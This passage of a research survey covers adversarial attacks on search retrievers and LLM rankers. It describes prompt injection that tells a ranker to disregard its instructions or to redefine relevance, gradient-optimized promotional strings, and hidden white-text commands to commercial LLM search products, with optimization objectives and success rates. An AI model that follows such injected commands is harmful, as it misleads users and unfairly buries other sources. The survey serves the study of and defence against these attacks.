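Retrievers that use the dot product were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, but vulnerability also varied among the cosine models. In E5, even unrelated texts have similar vectors. The attacker's message alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with random queries, compared with 0.02 in MiniLM, which was harder to attack. When all the vectors lie in a narrow region, a passage near the middle of it is close to many queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attack success rose with this crowding, but they compared only a few models, which also differ in other ways, and they leave the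 cause to future work.

### Getting one chosen page retrieved

An attacker can write anything in a planted passage, but the travel agency may want searchers to find its existing page. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take a document that the retriever leaves out of the candidate set and try to get it in by replacing words. The attacker sees only the final list, after a reranker has reordered the candidates, and trains a surrogate retriever on such lists.

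The attack divides the vectors of the retrieved documents into a few clusters, five in the experiments on full documents. The cluster centres v₁, …, vₙ represent different topics among the results. A small network turns the target document's vector into n versions w₁, …, wₙ, one for each centre. The attack then looks for edits that minimize

−Σ_i log [ exp(w_i · v_i / τ) / (exp(w_i · v_i / τ) + Σ_j exp(w_i · u_j / τ)) ]

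where the u_j are the vectors of the target's nearest neighbours outside the candidate set, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls as each version moves towards its own centre and away from those neighbours. This is called contrastive learning, and the n versions are the "views" in the method's name, multi-view contrastive attack. As in PRADA, gradients of the loss pick the words to replace and guide the choice of synonyms. The replacements come from the documents already retrieved.

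The table shows the share of MS MARCO documents that entered the top 100, by starting rank. Each word-replacement attack could change up to 50 words, while PAT added a ten-token trigger.

| Attack | From ranks 101 to 200 | From ranks 201 to 1,000 | From below rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 70.2% | 36.0% | 27.1% |
| PRADA | 74.7% | 43.1% | 33.0% |
| Query words pasted over text | 88.1% | 58.0% | 35.8% |
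| Multi-view contrastive attack | 92.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% |

PRADA and PAT, both designed for rerankers, did worse than crude keyword stuffing. Liu and colleagues say this is because a reranker compares individual words of the query and the document, while a dense retriever compares only their overall vectors. The new attack has only a small advantage over stuffing for documents that were already close to the cut-off, but it is harder to detect. A term-spam detector flagged 7% to 44% of its documents, depending on the threshold, compared with 31% to 90% of the stuffed ones.

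### From the candidate set to the top of the results

A retrieved document must still rank well when the candidates are re-ranked. Liu and colleagues used a cross-encoder to re-rank the candidates, including the documents their attack had added. On a mixed set of targets, the added documents ranked 78.6 out of 100 on average, and only 2.1% of them reached the top ten. Since the attack had got 69.9% of its targets into the candidate set, about 1.5% of all targets reached the final top ten, and none of those that started below rank 1,000 did.

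A cross-encoder can catch what the retriever missed because it compares the document with the query word by word. A text that lies near the average of many queries, or near a cluster of good documents, may not answer any query. The planted passages in the other studies face the same problem, and most of those experiments measured only the retriever's ranking. Li, Lupart and colleagues tested their documents on a cross-encoder and on RankLLaMA, and outperformed HotFlip on most datasets. But documents in which they had replaced 30% of the words at random did better still, probably because the other 70% was still relevant text.

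Edits that raise a document's rank in a reranker can also make the dense retriever drop it. Liu and colleagues used PRADA to edit documents in the top 100, and the reranker ranked nearly all of them higher. When they gave the edited documents to the dense retriever, 38.6% no longer made the top 100. With PAT, 22.1% dropped out, perhaps because it adds text without removing any. Success rates from studies that skip retrieval are therefore too high for a full search system.

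The same applies to an LLM ranker, which receives only the documents that retrieval has selected. A command in a page to rank it first has no effect if the page is not among them. The command can also make retrieval less likely, since it adds words unrelated to the query. The promotional sentences that Parry and colleagues tested lowered passages in BM25's ranking, and a similar drop could push a page near the cut-off out of the candidate set. An attacker could combine the two attacks by using the command as the fixed message and adding tokens optimized to get the passage retrieved.

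Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a similar combination on a chat program that retrieves passages and gives the top three to an LLM, which answers questions instead of ranking. They hid ten planted passages, each with a negative description of Harry Potter and optimized tokens, in the text of the seven novels. For 20 questions about the character, at least one planted passage reached the LLM 65% of the time, and 35% of the answers were negative. Without the optimized tokens, the passages reached the LLM for only one question, and none of the answers was negative.

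## Instructions hidden in documents

monoT5 is the trained ranker that completes a fixed template with "true" or "false". The template consists of the label "Query:" and the query, the label "Document:" and the document, and finally the label "Relevant:". Website owners who know this template can write its labels, or even the answer they want, into their own pages. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested whether this raises a page's rank.

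One example is a passage that says only that fleas live a long time and then advertises flea remedies. monoT5 scored it 0.11 for the query "How long do fleas live?". Adding "Relevant: true" at the front raised the score to 0.25, and adding "true" twice raised it to 0.46.

### Words from monoT5's template

In the main experiment, the researchers reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. They edited one passage at a time, adding a word or phrase one to five times at the start, at the end or at random positions. The attacker needs to know the template, but not the query or the ranker's weights. The table gives the average number of places gained on the 2019 queries and, in brackets, the share of passages that rose. Each figure is for the most effective position and number of repetitions.

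| Added text | monoT5-small | monoT5-base | monoT5-large | monoT5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +12.8 (50%) | +63.6 (78%) | +14.8 (56%) | −4.3 (38%) |
| relevant: true | +5.4 (48%) | +31.1 (64%) | +4.7 (52%) | −5.1 (39%) |
| relevant: false | +4.2 (47%) | +47.4 (71%) | +9.0 (48%) | −3.1 (41%) |
| irrelevant | −1.4 (34%) | +30.5 (68%) | −3.8 (34%) | −7.1 (31%) |
| information: | +111.7 (87%) | +57.4 (77%) | −4.3 (36%) | +6.2 (50%) |
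| information: bar | +22.1 (54%) | +31.6 (70%) | +28.2 (56%) | +21.5 (57%) |

Words from the template worked on at most 78% of passages, so the attack often succeeds without knowledge of the query, but not for every query. It failed on the largest model, which has three billion parameters. The additions also had less effect on passages that already ranked high, so a page near the top would probably gain less than these averages suggest.

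Parry and colleagues describe BM25 as unaffected. None of the template words raised a passage in its ranking, but adding them lowered passages by an average of 22 places for one word and 41 for two, because BM25 corrects for passage length.

### A learned association

Adding "relevant: false" to a passage worked better than adding "relevant: true" on three of the four sizes of monoT5, which suggests that the model does not treat the added words as a command or as a statement about the passage. Adding "irrelevant" raised 68% of passages on the base model. "Information: bar", a meaningless control phrase, raised passages by more than 20 places on every model size, which no phrase from the template did.

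Electra, a BERT-style cross-encoder, also responded to such words. Adding "relevant:" five times at the end of a passage moved it up an average of 7 places, while "significant" moved it up 27 and "pertinent" 30. Electra uses no template, so a template cannot explain these gains.

A better explanation is that training on labelled pairs left both models associating certain words with high scores, whatever the query. Wang and colleagues similarly found that "earthquakes" and "Wikipedia" repeatedly raised scores in BERT rankers. monoT5 can't carry out a request, since it only outputs a probability for a fixed answer. Added text can only make a passage look more or less like those the model learned to score highly. The study doesn't establish where the associations come from.

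Overall, the results got only slightly worse. When the researchers added text to every non-relevant passage, choosing for each one the addition that moved it most, monoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

### Commands to an LLM ranker

An LLM ranker uses a model trained to follow written instructions, and the ranking prompt contains both its instructions and the documents in one continuous text. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a document can exploit this by including its own instructions. They wrote two commands, both of which put a marker (an arbitrary string of characters) in the target document, followed by a few lines addressed to the model.

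With one command, which Qian and colleagues call decision objective hijacking, the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and only report which passage contains the marker. With the other, decision criteria hijacking, the attacker leaves the ranking task in place but defines the marked passage as the most relevant, whatever its content.

An attacker who tries to replace the ranking task has to ask for an answer in the format the ranker expects, such as the letter A or B, so the attacker has to know which prompt scheme the ranker uses. A command that redefines relevance leaves the answer format to the ranker's own prompt, so the same text can work with any scheme.

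Neither command requires gradients or a surrogate, because both work through the meaning of ordinary sentences, which any instruction-following model can process. The attacker also doesn't need to know the query, since neither command mentions the subject of the page. The travel agency could paste the same few lines into every page on its site without checking its rank afterwards, whereas PRADA needs up to 50 checks for a single page and query.

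Injection can also affect documents that the attacker hasn't touched. A cross-encoder scores each candidate separately, so an edit to the agency's page doesn't change the score of a government page. A pairwise prompt contains both pages, so a command to choose the marked one is also a command to reject the other. *SCI-Defense* (2026) credits earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues with showing that injected text can suppress competitors in deployed LLM search products.

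Qian and colleagues attribute the weakness to two failures. The model does not reliably separate a document's content from the instructions around it, and it does not keep to the original instructions when later ones conflict with them. Both explanations describe the models' behaviour, since the study did not examine their internals.

### How often the commands work

The researchers ran up to 4,096 comparisons for each combination of model, prompt scheme, command and query set. For pairwise prompts, they paired a passage that had the highest relevance grade with a lower-graded one, and for setwise and listwise prompts, they used four passages with different grades. Each model first judged the passages without an attack. The researchers then added a command to the end of a passage the model had not preferred and asked again. The attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage or ranked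 it first.

The table shows the success rates on the 2019 queries. "Replace" is the command that replaces the task, and "redefine" is the one that redefines relevance.

| Model | Pairwise, replace | Pairwise, redefine | Setwise, replace | Setwise, redefine | Listwise, replace | Listwise, redefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 3.1% | 92.1% | 69.4% | 16.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
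| Qwen3-14B | 85.3% | 98.2% | 91.3% | 96.9% | 49.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.7% | 52.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.1% | 91.6% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6% | 71.0% | 97.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 99.9% |

Hidden instructions that replaced the ranking task worked best with pairwise prompts, where a single letter decides the result. They worked less well with listwise prompts, probably because they told the model to name one passage when the task called for a complete ranking. Instructions that redefined relevance worked almost every time on the larger models with listwise prompts.

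The weakest listwise results are close to chance. Qwen3-8B put the attacked passage first in 20.0% and 28.6% of cases, and randomly ordering four passages would put it first in 25%. Some of the high rates are also based on few trials. Gemma-3-27B returned valid lists in only 256 trials with one command and 293 with the other.

The study reports no control with neutral inserted text of the same length, so some of the changes could come from the disruption alone. Comparing the two commands provides a partial check. Qwen3-1.7B switched its pairwise choice in 99.8% of cases with one command and 3.1% with the other, so the wording clearly matters.

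### Repeating the experiment

In a study published in February 2026, Yin and colleagues reran the tests on the same eight models. They found that the original prompt for replacing the task in listwise ranking had an error that made models return invalid answers, and they corrected it after consulting the original researchers. The corrected prompt no longer matched the ones for pairwise and setwise ranking, so they left listwise task replacement out of their later comparisons.

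Most of the other results held up. On the 2019 queries, the new success rates differed from the old ones by an average of 2 percentage points for pairwise prompts and 3 to 6 points for setwise prompts. For the corrected listwise command, the average difference was 10 points. The success rate fell from 79.0% to 54.6% against Llama-3.3-70B and from 59.3% to 40.4% against GPT-4.1-mini.

For Qwen3-8B, the success rate of redefining relevance rose from 61.7% to 83.8% in setwise ranking and from 28.6% to 37.9% in listwise ranking, but fell from 26.8% to 8.0% in pairwise ranking. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences between the two software set-ups caused these changes. With about 4,000 trials, sampling error would be at most one or two percentage points, so a single success rate for one of these models can be much less certain than the number of trials suggests.

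### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are easier to hijack. This may be because stronger models are better at following instructions wherever they appear. The new study broadly confirms their conclusion with more sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For pairwise prompts that redefine relevance, the attack success rate on Gemma 3 rose from 3.9% with one billion parameters to 38.2% with four billion and 91.6% with twelve billion.

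There are several exceptions. On the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the same attack succeeded only 71.0% of the time. On Qwen3, it succeeded 75.3% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters, 3.3% with 1.7 billion and 98.2% with 14 billion. When the command replaced the task, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the smallest Qwen3, the highest rate in that family.

In a smaller test in the original study, the larger model was less vulnerable, contrary to the main result. Qian and colleagues took ten queries on popular topics and ranked the first ten Google results for each with pairwise prompts. They then edited the page that the model had put last, adding a command that redefined relevance. They repeated this with eleven wordings of the ranking prompt. The average shift was between 2.1 and 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, and between 0.75 and 2.25 with Llama-3-70B. Ten queries are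 too few to overturn the main result, but these were the only tests on whole web pages, so the relation between model size and vulnerability may depend on the kind of document.

### The position of the command and the length of the document

Qian and colleagues also tried putting the command that redefines relevance at the start of the passage and concluded that its position made no difference. Their results for Qwen3-32B with pairwise prompts are a large exception, with success falling from 95.1% when the command was at the end of the passage to 58.8% when it was at the start. Yin and colleagues found nearly the same drop, from 95.4% to 57.9%.

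For most other models, the command's position hardly mattered in pairwise ranking but mattered more in setwise ranking. On most sizes of Qwen3, commands that redefined relevance succeeded about 20 percentage points more often at the end of a passage than at the start. Gemma 3 showed a gap of about 10 to 20 points when the command replaced the task. The researchers suggest that a pairwise prompt, with only two passages, has less competing text to dilute the command, wherever it appears.

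Parry and colleagues found the reverse for monoT5, which usually responded more to words at the start. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of ranker a search engine uses therefore has no single best position for added text. A search engine that cuts off long pages would remove a command at the end, but the passages in these tests were far too short to be cut off.

Yin and colleagues added four specialized collections, covering biomedical research, arguments, fact-checking and encyclopedia entries, to test whether the attacks' success depends on subject matter. Models that were vulnerable on general web passages were also vulnerable on these collections, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of success rates. Every model was slightly less vulnerable on the specialized collections.

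The attack succeeded most often on the encyclopedia entries, which average about 50 words, less often on the biomedical texts (161 words), and less often still on the arguments (292 words). Yin and colleagues suggest that a long document dilutes the command. But success was even lower on the fact-checking texts, which average 214 words and so are shorter than the arguments. The researchers attribute this to the fact-checking collection's two relevance grades, which leave less variety among the candidates, though one might equally expect similar documents to be easier to swap. Adding the same command to shortened and full versions of the same documents would be a cleaner test of length.

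### Damage to the whole ranking

Yin and colleagues also measured the quality of complete rankings for the 2019 queries in their setwise pipeline. They added a command to every irrelevant candidate, so the results are a worst case. An attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

The table gives nDCG@10. BM25's own order, without any LLM, scored 0.506.

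| Model | No attack | Replace, end | Replace, start | Redefine, end | Redefine, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.376 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.401 | 0.185 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
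| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.681 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

With Llama-3.3-70B, the worst attack reduced nDCG@10 from 0.729 to 0.074, leaving almost nothing relevant in the top ten. Nearly all the attacked rankings were worse than BM25's order, so the search engine would have done better without the LLM. The exceptions were Flan-T5, an older Google model that the attacks hardly affected, and Llama-3.1-8B in one setting.

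Commands at the end of the passage did more damage than commands at the start on 14 of the 15 models tested, by an average of 0.11. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token. This design gave no protection, and the model had the largest average loss of the 15.

Yin and colleagues read these results as further evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable, but a model with a higher score before the attack can also lose more. Averaged over the four attacks, every Qwen3 model ended up with an nDCG@10 between 0.15 and 0.30. The smallest model lost 0.30 and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.55, and most of that difference comes from their scores before the attack. The attacks succeeded more often on the encyclopedia entries than on the 2019 web passages but reduced nDCG@10 by less.

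A single attacker would do much less harm. If the top ten results are all equally relevant and one irrelevant page takes first place, pushing the others down, nDCG@10 would fall from 1 to 0.78. That is a considerable loss from one page, but much smaller than the drop in the table.

### One attacked document in a complete system

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested commands in one document at a time. Their system retrieves ten Amazon products for each query. Qwen3-8B reorders them with a listwise prompt, then recommends three of the top five in a separate step. The researchers attacked products that the model had ranked tenth by adding to their text a command that redefined relevance. They used 200 queries with each of two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever.

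When the researchers guaranteed the product a place among the ten candidates, the command moved it to about fourth place on average. It entered the top five for 65.0% of queries in the BM25 set and 73.5% in the other set. Qwen3-8B with a listwise prompt had been one of the weakest cases in the earlier tests, but those tests counted only first place, and this attack can raise a product several places without putting it first.

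The attack was far less successful when the retriever had to find the product with the command already in its text. BM25 still had 50.5% of the attacked products among its ten results, and the dense retriever had 68.0%. The LLM's recommendations included 12.0% and 17.5%, respectively. The command contains no words about the product, so it weakens the match with the query. The drop would probably be smaller in a system that passes 100 candidates to the LLM, because a product could fall many places and still be included.

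### Why Flan-T5 resists

Flan-T5 is a version of T5 that Google trained further to follow instructions. With pairwise and setwise prompts, the average attack success rate was 3.2% on Flan-T5-Large and 3.3% on Flan-T5-XL. With listwise prompts, the rate was 0%, but Flan-T5 returned no valid lists even without an attack, so this isn't evidence of resistance.

Poor ranking ability doesn't explain the result, since Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.695 without an attack. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 0.41, while Flan-T5-XL lost nothing. When a command at the start of the passage redefined relevance, Flan-T5-XL's score rose to 0.714. The commands may have made the irrelevant passages look less relevant, as any unrelated text might.

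Yin and colleagues propose two explanations, both based on T5's design. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have only a decoder, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This may make decoder-only models give too much weight to late instructions. T5's first training task, filling in missing stretches of text, may also have taught it to notice passages that don't fit their surroundings.

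The results offer little support for the first explanation. Commands at the start of a passage can harm decoder-only models almost as much as commands at the end. When the command redefined relevance, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.105 with it at the start and 0.098 with it at the end. Flan-T5-Large itself responded more to late commands. In pairwise ranking, commands that replaced the task succeeded 4.3% of the time at the end of the passage and 0.9% at the start.

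monoT5 is a problem for both explanations. It has the same encoder-decoder design and the same first training task, but repeating "relevant:" at the front of a passage, which plainly does not fit the text, raised most passages on the base model. Results from other tasks also count against a general resistance. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reports more successful attacks on a Flan model than on Llama 2. Ganiuly (2025), in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat*, included Flan-T5-Large in tests on tasks such as translation and summarization, and found the open models more vulnerable than GPT-4.

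Differences in instruction training are another possible explanation. Google trained Flan-T5, released in 2022, on a large collection of language tasks with set formats. Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) and Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini (all spring 2025) are general assistants trained to handle requests in almost any form. Flan-T5 may ignore an unexpected command in a passage for the same reason that it fails to produce a list when prompted for one. No experiment has tested this. A test would require training an encoder-decoder model and a decoder-only model on the same instructions, then attacking both.

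If this explanation is right, Flan-T5 can resist commands even though monoT5 is vulnerable to certain words. monoT5 would respond to those words because of associations it learned from relevance labels, and Flan-T5 never had that training. Flan-T5 could still have associations of its own, and either model's scores can change without it following a command. The two studies don't settle this, since neither tested template words on Flan-T5 or commands on monoT5.

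The contrast between the two models is also smaller than it first appears, because rising 64 places among 1,000 passages is easier than becoming the model's first choice. In the worst-case tests on the 2019 queries, nDCG@10 fell by 0.03 for monoT5, by at most 0.004 for Flan-T5-XL, and by up to 0.655 for Llama-3.3-70B. The differences in set-up are too small to explain this gap.

### Newer models

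All the models in these ranking tests date from 2025 or earlier. A non-exhaustive literature search in October 2026 found no ranking test of these commands on a frontier model released in 2026. Developers may have made newer models better at ignoring commands in documents, but the attack success rates on GPT-4.1-mini can't show whether they have.

The closest recent evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in tasks where an AI agent uses outside content. An LLM judged that the attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. These rates cannot be compared with the ones for ranking, because an attack on an agent counts only if the agent takes a harmful action, whereas an attack on a ranker only has to make it name a different passage.

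## Optimized and persuasive text written for LLM rankers

Text can change an LLM ranker's results without explicitly telling it what to do. Some researchers have used gradients to find such text, as HotFlip does with trained rankers, or tested many drafts on the ranker, as PRADA does with each synonym. Others have tried to make a page more convincing, as website owners have long done for search engines. Most of their experiments rank products in lists of ten or fewer.

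### Raising the probability of an answer

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They added a string s, which they call a strategic text sequence, to one machine's description. The attack looks for the s that solves

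minimize −log P("1. [target product's name]" | prompt containing s)

where P is the probability that the model begins its answer with those words. The search uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method that other researchers designed to get past chatbots' safety training. It starts from a row of asterisks and replaces one token at a time, shortlisting replacements as HotFlip does.

This probability, unlike a cross-encoder's relevance score, depends on the ranker's instructions, the competing products and their order in the prompt. Only one product can come first, so the products' probabilities add up to at most 1. If the travel agency's chance of being named first rises from 0.02 to 0.60, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.5, and its competitors together have at most 0.40. The string only has to make the model more likely to write the product's name, even if it doesn't make the product look relevant.

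One target was a $199 machine that Llama-2 almost never recommended to people asking for an affordable one. It reached first place after 100 rounds of optimizing a string of text. An $89 machine that usually came second took 1,000 rounds. The products were listed in the same order throughout both optimizations. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list over 200 runs, the string improved the expensive machine's rank in only about 40% of them. The cheaper machine's string lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list during optimization as well made both strings more reliable.

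The evidence is thin because it comes from only two products, one model and one request. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran the published code on five datasets and obtained valid strings on only one. The strings are also easy to spot because they consist of fragments such as "expect formatted XVI RETedly".

### Making the text readable

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, added two terms to the objective to make the text less conspicuous. Their attack minimizes

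λ₁ · E_rank + λ₂ · E_flu + λ₃ · E_ngram

E_rank is the same loss as before. E_flu is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability, and E_ngram penalizes phrases that suggest manipulation, such as "top choice". In the experiments, the weights were 50, 1 and 5. Like the aggressive attack of Song and colleagues, StealthRank optimizes mixtures of words, then converts them into real tokens. It adds random noise to each step, a technique called Langevin dynamics, to explore more options.

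The fluency and stealth terms can conflict. In a test on coffee machines, giving fluency more weight than in the standard version slightly improved the average rank, from 1.2 to 1.1, but raised the share of texts containing a banned word from 6% to 88%. Open praise is probably the most natural way to promote a product, so optimizing for fluency alone favors it.

RAF (Rank Anything First), which Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, introduced, avoids the conversion step by choosing real tokens one at a time from left to right, as PAT does. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, then computes for each

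w_tar · L_tar + w_read · L_read

L_tar is the loss for naming the target product, and L_read is low when the token is a likely continuation of the product's description. The weight on readability changes from token to token:

w_read = β · (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the next token is, and H_max is its largest possible value. If only one word is likely to come next, H is close to zero and readability gets nearly its full weight, β. If many words would fit, readability gets little weight and the ranking term determines the choice.

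Both studies used the same collection of products and the same four open models, so their results should be similar. The table gives the target's average rank in each study, with the RAF figures averaged over books, cameras and coffee machines.

| Ranker | Strategic text sequence, StealthRank study | StealthRank, StealthRank study | Strategic text sequence, RAF study | StealthRank, RAF study | RAF, RAF study |
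|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.50 | 1.46 | 6.46 | 6.41 | 3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.40 | 1.46 | 5.68 | 5.60 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.50 | 2.10 | 6.38 | 5.96 | 3.84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.80 | 2.50 | 6.42 | 4.67 | 3.91 |

If each product in a list of ten takes a turn as the target, the target's average rank without an attack is 5.5. By that standard, StealthRank almost always succeeded in its own study and mostly failed in the other. Xing and colleagues write that earlier tests always put the target last in the prompt, but Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random during evaluation. The length of the added text and the tuning may also have differed, so the difference in results remains unexplained.

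RAF's texts also worked on other small models. For cameras, texts optimized on Llama-3.1-8B gave average ranks between 3.32 and 3.92 on the other three models. On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, the average was 5.76. Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness because StealthRank averaged 5.95, but neither average is better than the 5.5 expected with no attack.

Readable text can still be false or repetitive. RAF raised the book *The Lost Expedition* to first place with a sentence saying it had won the Pulitzer Prize, and RAF's objective does not require such claims to be true. RAF also sometimes used the same stock phrases, such as "stainless steel body", for unrelated products.

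All three methods need access to a model's weights and fit the text to a particular ranking prompt. Nimase and colleagues found the methods weaker than ordinary rewriting when the attacker did not know the prompt.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can query the ranker doesn't need its weights. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, another method for getting past safety training. They look for the text a that solves

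maximize E[S(a ⊕ d)], with a in the set A of permitted texts

where a ⊕ d is the target document with the text in front. S is the product's score in the LLM's answer. With eight products, the first one mentioned scores 8, the last scores 1, and any product left out scores 0. The attack maximizes the average because the order of the documents and the model's wording vary from run to run.

In each round, an attacking LLM receives its earlier attempts with their scores and proposes several revisions of each. The attack averages each revision's score over two answers from the ranker and keeps the best revisions for the next round. It stops when the average is within one point of the maximum.

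Pfrommer and colleagues collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of products, with eight brands of each, and promoted the lowest-ranked product of each kind. They first swapped brand names between pages to find out what determines the ranking without an attack. Every model tended to favour documents near the start of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings also depended heavily on brand names and very little on page content, but it was still among the easiest models to manipulate through the pages.

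| Ranker | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

Moving these products to random positions would have achieved roughly 34% to 44% of the possible gain, so the attack did better than chance on every model.

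Sonar Large Online is a model with web access from the search company Perplexity. The researchers put the edited pages on a web server under random addresses and gave the model the links. Each page contained 15 copies of the text found for GPT-4 Turbo, in case the system read only part of the page. The attack transferred to this commercial system, which the researchers had not queried when searching for the text. But because they supplied the links, the test did not measure whether the system would retrieve the pages on its own. For Perplexity's full search tool, Pfrommer and colleagues have only anecdotal examples.

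The search can produce openly promotional text because nothing in its objective forbids it. When Tang and colleagues compared it with StealthRank, its texts were more fluent, but between 50% and 76% of them contained a banned phrase. In the later comparison by Nimase and colleagues, tree search was the strongest kind of attack and the only one that could test its text on the deployed system.

### Pages that promote themselves

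In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) wrote their texts by hand. They created 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news sites, then asked two commercial products, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, for recommendations. Some pages contained a hidden message in tiny white text.

When a fictitious camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% of the time with one. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. In a separate test with two fictitious cameras, Bing always recommended both when neither page contained an attack. When one page did, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as its competitor, because it recommended the competitor less often.

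Most of these messages were commands, but some attacks worked without one. On Bing, greeting the system by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. The researchers also attacked plugins, which are outside services that a chatbot can choose to call, by changing their descriptions. Wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors influenced GPT-4 and Claude 3, but moderate praise did not.

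Repeating the user's words also helped. If the user asked for the best camera and the page said "This is the best camera to buy", the answer mentioned only that camera 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% for other wordings. Conventional search optimization advice also recommends matching the query, so Nestaas and colleagues question whether all such persuasion should count as an attack.

A page can also promote a different page, which is impossible with a cross-encoder. The researchers hid a message on one page telling Bing to cite only a certain news site. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for messages on the promoted page. It worked best when the page with the message came last in the search results. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention that page, so a user would have seen no sign of the cause.

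Most of the queries named the researchers' own web domain, because new pages would not have appeared in an ordinary search. The exception used their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked high. The researchers claimed in a footnote there that GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and both search products then often failed to cite the laboratory's main website. Nestaas and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protections, so the success rates may be out of date.

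### Rewriting a whole page

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) proposed generative engine optimization, or editing a page so that an LLM search system gives it more space in its answers. This practice resembles white-hat search optimization more than an attack. For each query, they took the top five Google results, had an LLM rewrite one, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer from all five with citations. Their benchmark has 10,000 queries, 1,000 of them for testing.

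"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" compares nine ways of rewriting a web page to make it more visible in answers written by an LLM. They include simpler language, a more authoritative tone and keyword stuffing. One measure of visibility is the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page, and another gives more weight to early sentences. Adding citations, quotations or statistics worked best, raising visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% on Perplexity. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would raise a page's share of an answer from 20% to 28%.

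Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found much less benefit. They tested similar rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries in six subject areas and measured how many places earlier the LLM cited the page:

Δ = (rank before rewriting) − (rank after rewriting)

The table shows the average for GPT-4o-mini. In the last row, the page is unchanged but comes first in the model's prompt.

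| Change | Retail | Video games | Books | Web | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics added | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Several styles combined | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Summary for LLMs added at the front | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Original page placed first | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

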